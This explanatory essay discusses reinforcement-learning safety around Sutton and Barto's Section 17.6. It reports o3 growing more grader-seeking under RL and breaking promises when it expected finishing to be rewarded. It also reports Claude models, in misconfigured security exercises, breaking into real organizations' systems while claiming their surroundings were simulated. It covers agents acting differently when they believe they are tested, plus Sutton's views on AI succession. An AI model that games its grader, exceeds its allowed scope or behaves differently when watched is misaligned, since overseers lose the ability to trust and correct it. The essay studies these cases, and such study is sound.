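| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late model broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred finishing the task.

The pattern also appeared in style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described conflicts between users, leaders and a fictional EU law, its choices changed much less over training. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, and not just to any stated preference.

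Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards had a similar effect. The trained model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model away from it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This policy represents its grader and uses that representation, although Turner is right that a policy need not represent reward.

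Meinke, a co-author of both the o3 study and the Apollo Research framework, believes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The published tests don't yet support a claim that broad. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and the o3 copies had no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, but failed to replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RL doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

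The o3 results are strong evidence that RL can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, the claim Turner's essay mainly disputes. A model might instead seek the grader's approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding training that would change that goal. The test can't distinguish these motives, because both make the model do what it thinks the grader wants. But a model that sought approval only to protect another goal would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect that goal.

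## What Section 17.6 says about letting learning machines act in the real world

Even with a good reward, a designer has to decide where the agent should learn and how much damage it may do while learning. The rest of Section 17.6 is about these decisions.

Sutton and Barto begin with a talk that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, gave at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000. Simon used two Greek myths to illustrate the promise and danger of new knowledge. Prometheus stole fire from the gods to benefit humanity, while Pandora's box released untold troubles when opened. Simon thought every new technology would bring both promise and danger, but he urged people to see themselves as designers of their future rather than spectators. Sutton and Barto apply this to RL, which they say can benefit society but can also do harm if people deploy it carelessly.

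### Learning in simulation

In a simulator, an agent can make mistakes without damaging itself or anything else. It can also gather almost unlimited experience, usually more cheaply and much faster than in the real world. When the second edition came out in 2018, most applications of RL trained their agents in simulators.

Sutton and Barto nonetheless argue that RL will reach its full potential only when agents "act, explore, and learn in our world". Their main reason is that simulators are often inaccurate, so a policy that works well in one may work badly or even dangerously in the real world. They expect this problem to be worst where results depend on how people behave, as in education, healthcare, transportation and public policy.

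The gap can be large even in a system made up mostly of boilers and pipes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The agent had trained in a simulator calibrated with data from the real plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's energy totals were within 6% of the measured ones.

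In simulation, the agent's operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18% lower than the 8.8 cents for the factory's ordinary rule-based controller. Over three days in the real plant, the agent's costs were slightly higher than the ordinary controller's, at 8.6 cents compared with 8.3. The agent also fell further short of the target temperature, by 3.5 °C compared with 1.1 °C.

Developers can avoid both the simulator and the risks of exploration by training an agent on records of past operation, a method called offline RL. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from offline RL in a working data center. However, such records contain little information about actions nobody has tried.

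### When a test reaches the real world

A simulator protects the outside world only if the agent can't get out of it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which this protection failed. An outside partner had built security exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

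These were tests of already trained models, so they aren't examples of an agent doing harm while it learns. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found no other cases of similar severity.

The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they kept going. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it continued the attack in most re-runs.

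Sutton and Barto recommend simulators because mistakes there do no real damage. But an agent that assumes its mistakes are harmless becomes dangerous if it wrongly believes it is in a simulator.

The incidents also show a limit of simulation as a safety test. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, where the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so we can't infer from this result how often they would do the same in the real world. Section 17.6 considers whether a simulator represents the world accurately, but not whether an agent might behave differently because it believes it is in a simulation.

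### Harm during learning

Sutton and Barto then ask how an agent can get enough experience to learn a good policy without harming its environment, other agents or itself, a problem known as safe exploration. They add that a more realistic aim is to keep the probability of harm acceptably low.

Example 6.6, in the chapter on temporal-difference learning, is a good illustration of Section 17.6, which has no example of its own. An agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal square in the same row, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value nine times out of ten and otherwise moves at random.

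The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. Q-learning learns this route because its estimates don't account for the agent's random moves. Sarsa's do, so it learns a longer route away from the edge. A route along the top of the grid takes 17 steps.

One random move in four points towards the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. The chance of falling somewhere along the ten squares is

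1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The agent has to start again after each fall, so it averages 0.22/0.78, or about 0.29, falls per completed trip. At 100 points each, falls lower its score by about 29 points per trip, whereas the detour along the top lowers it by only 4. (This rough estimate leaves out the risk at the start square and the steps that random moves waste.) Q-learning therefore finds the route that would be best without random moves, but scores lower than Sarsa while it is still making them.

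The example shows that exploration can itself be dangerous, and that some algorithms don't account for this danger when they choose a route. But it doesn't show how to explore safely. Sarsa learns that the cliff is bad only by falling off it, which is acceptable in a grid where the agent can start again, but the first fall might destroy a real robot.

Sarsa also has no limit on how often it may fall. It stays away from the edge because the penalty for a fall is 100, and with a small enough penalty it would take the shorter route. If the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both algorithms settle on the route along the edge. That is harmless in this grid, because nothing else can push the agent off. On a real cliff there might be wind, and both algorithms would allow for it only if it blew during training.

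### What control engineering offers

Sutton and Barto's model for handling these risks is control engineering, which deals with systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Control engineers build a model of the system, check it against reality and test the controller extensively. They also have a large body of theory on when controllers that adjust themselves while running remain stable. Sutton and Barto call adapting these methods one of the most pressing tasks for RL research. They also warn that the theory's guarantees are not "iron-clad", because they depend on assumptions that may not hold.

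*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this with an agent that keeps a set of possible models of how its environment responds to its actions. The agent uses a policy only if the expected cost stays below a limit in every model. At first the models differ widely, so the agent has to be cautious. As it collects data, the models become more alike and more policies become acceptable.

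Under certain assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, the expected cost stays below the limit in every episode. The designer must know how far the initial model could be from the truth, and at least one policy must be safe for every possibility within that range. They point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. In the cliff example, the agent would need a rough map and a safe route before its first step.

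They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tires. The car started from a policy trained on recorded drives and kept learning on the track. In three training runs, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. A version that relied on the models' average prediction, instead of requiring every model to predict safety, had more serious collisions. However, the car used neural networks, while the proof covers a different kind of model (Gaussian processes).

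A limit on expected cost can also allow rare disasters. A route with a 1% chance of a 100-point fall has the same expected cost as a safe route that is one step longer. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits the probability of an accident in an episode. A 1% limit would rule out the route along the cliff edge, which has a 22% risk of a fall, however small the penalty for falling.

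With this method, an agent that starts with a safe policy stays within a known bound throughout training, but one that starts with an unsafe policy may exceed the bound at first. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, so these tests don't show that learning on the robots themselves would be safe.

Engineers can also leave the learned policy unchanged and correct its commands before they reach the motors. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a layer that did this substantially reduced constraint violations on a robot arm and a humanoid, with no measurable loss of performance in normal operation. The Darmstadt heating network had a simpler safeguard. If the temperature in a storage tank left a set range (45 to 85 °C during production), the ordinary controller took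 over until the temperature was back in range.

### Is advanced AI a different kind of problem?

Near the end of Section 17.6, Sutton and Barto claim that the hazards of RL "are not completely different" from those that engineers have already managed in optimization and control. Turner quotes and doubts this claim in his 2018 review. He admits he doesn't know the engineering solutions well, but considers the challenge of advanced AI to be of a "qualitatively different caliber". People would want extremely high confidence in such a system before switching it on, and he expects formal guarantees to be extremely hard to get.

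One of his reasons is that an AI system can't work out people's wants from their behavior alone. It also needs information about how rational they are. If someone takes the long way home, they may enjoy the walk or not know the shortcut. Control theory doesn't help, because it starts from a goal the engineer has already specified.

The best reply to Turner's objection is that control engineers have never had complete guarantees either. They made aircraft acceptably safe by combining imperfect theory with testing, operating limits and backup systems, all of which AI developers can use too. Sutton and Barto also claim less than the objection suggests. They ask developers to extend existing methods, not just apply them, and say that matching an agent's goal to our own "remains a challenge".

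In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, Barto (2019) makes the same comparison with control engineering but is clearer about when the danger is serious. People can tolerate the worst that can happen in a game. In applications where the worst outcome would be intolerable, Barto considers safety a critical challenge, both during learning and when a policy trained in simulation is put into use.

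This reply works well for systems like the heating network. Its engineers can measure the danger with a thermometer, they know roughly how wrong their model is, and they have an older controller to fall back on. With a general-purpose AI agent, nobody can list every kind of harm in advance, let alone measure it. An AI agent, unlike a boiler, may also behave differently when it is being tested, so any test of it provides weaker evidence. Engineers have also made their methods reliable partly by learning from accidents, but that doesn't help if the first serious accident is irreversible.

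Turner is therefore right about the most capable systems, but the older methods are still useful. Isolating the test environment, for example, is ordinary engineering practice, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its incidents.

### What Sutton and Barto have said since

Section 17.6 ends by returning to Simon. Sutton and Barto write that people can influence how their societies are governed, and so can help ensure that the benefits of a new technology outweigh the harm. They call the displacement of jobs by AI a "threat already here", but they see good reasons to believe that AI's benefits can outweigh the disruption.

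Sutton's own statements express much less concern about safety than the book does. He and Barto won the Turing Award in March 2025. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, he says concerns about AI are overblown and that he dislikes the term "AI safety". At a conference in Shanghai that September, he said some people and organizations were stoking fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

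In the undated abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and favors decentralized cooperation. He also describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is today. He gives four reasons:

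1. No government or organization can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four points but replies that succession could still go well or badly, so people should try to steer it. He suggests giving AI systems good values, as parents do with their children. Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, but doubts that there are universal values everyone can agree on. He thinks that people should accept how little control they have over the distant future, and that any change should be voluntary. But he doesn't explain how a change could be voluntary if it is inevitable and people can't refuse it.

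Sutton's views in the interview clearly depart from the book. Section 17.6 urges people to act as designers of their future and treats an agent whose goals differ from ours as a problem to solve. In the interview, Sutton expects AI systems to design their own successors, and he considers it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop in a particular way.

However, Sutton already held these views when he and Barto wrote the section. His slides *Creating Human-level AI* predict a computer Go champion for 2025, so they must predate AlphaGo's victories of 2016 and 2017. In them, he argues that AI systems "will not all be under our control", compares forcing them to serve people with slavery, and warns that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. The book's more cautious tone may therefore reflect its joint authorship more than Sutton's own opinion in 2018.

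Sutton still agrees with the book about learning in the real world. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab to build an agent that keeps learning in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). If such an agent also keeps exploring, it could do harm while learning for as long as it runs, not just during initial training.

Barto has stayed closer to Section 17.6 than Sutton has. In a joint interview with the Associated Press, *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025), he disagreed with Sutton's dismissal of the risks and said people must be "cognizant of potential unexpected consequences". However, Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports that both consider current fears overblown, although Barto made his optimism conditional on "sufficient caution".

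Barto has also criticized AI companies by appealing to engineering practice, as the book does. According to heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, he told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering, and compared it to building a bridge and having people use it. He is less confident that engineering already has an answer to alignment. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview with Brodsky, he calls alignment "a non-trivial problem" and hopes that RL can help AI systems adopt their users' values, but says he has no prescription for doing so.
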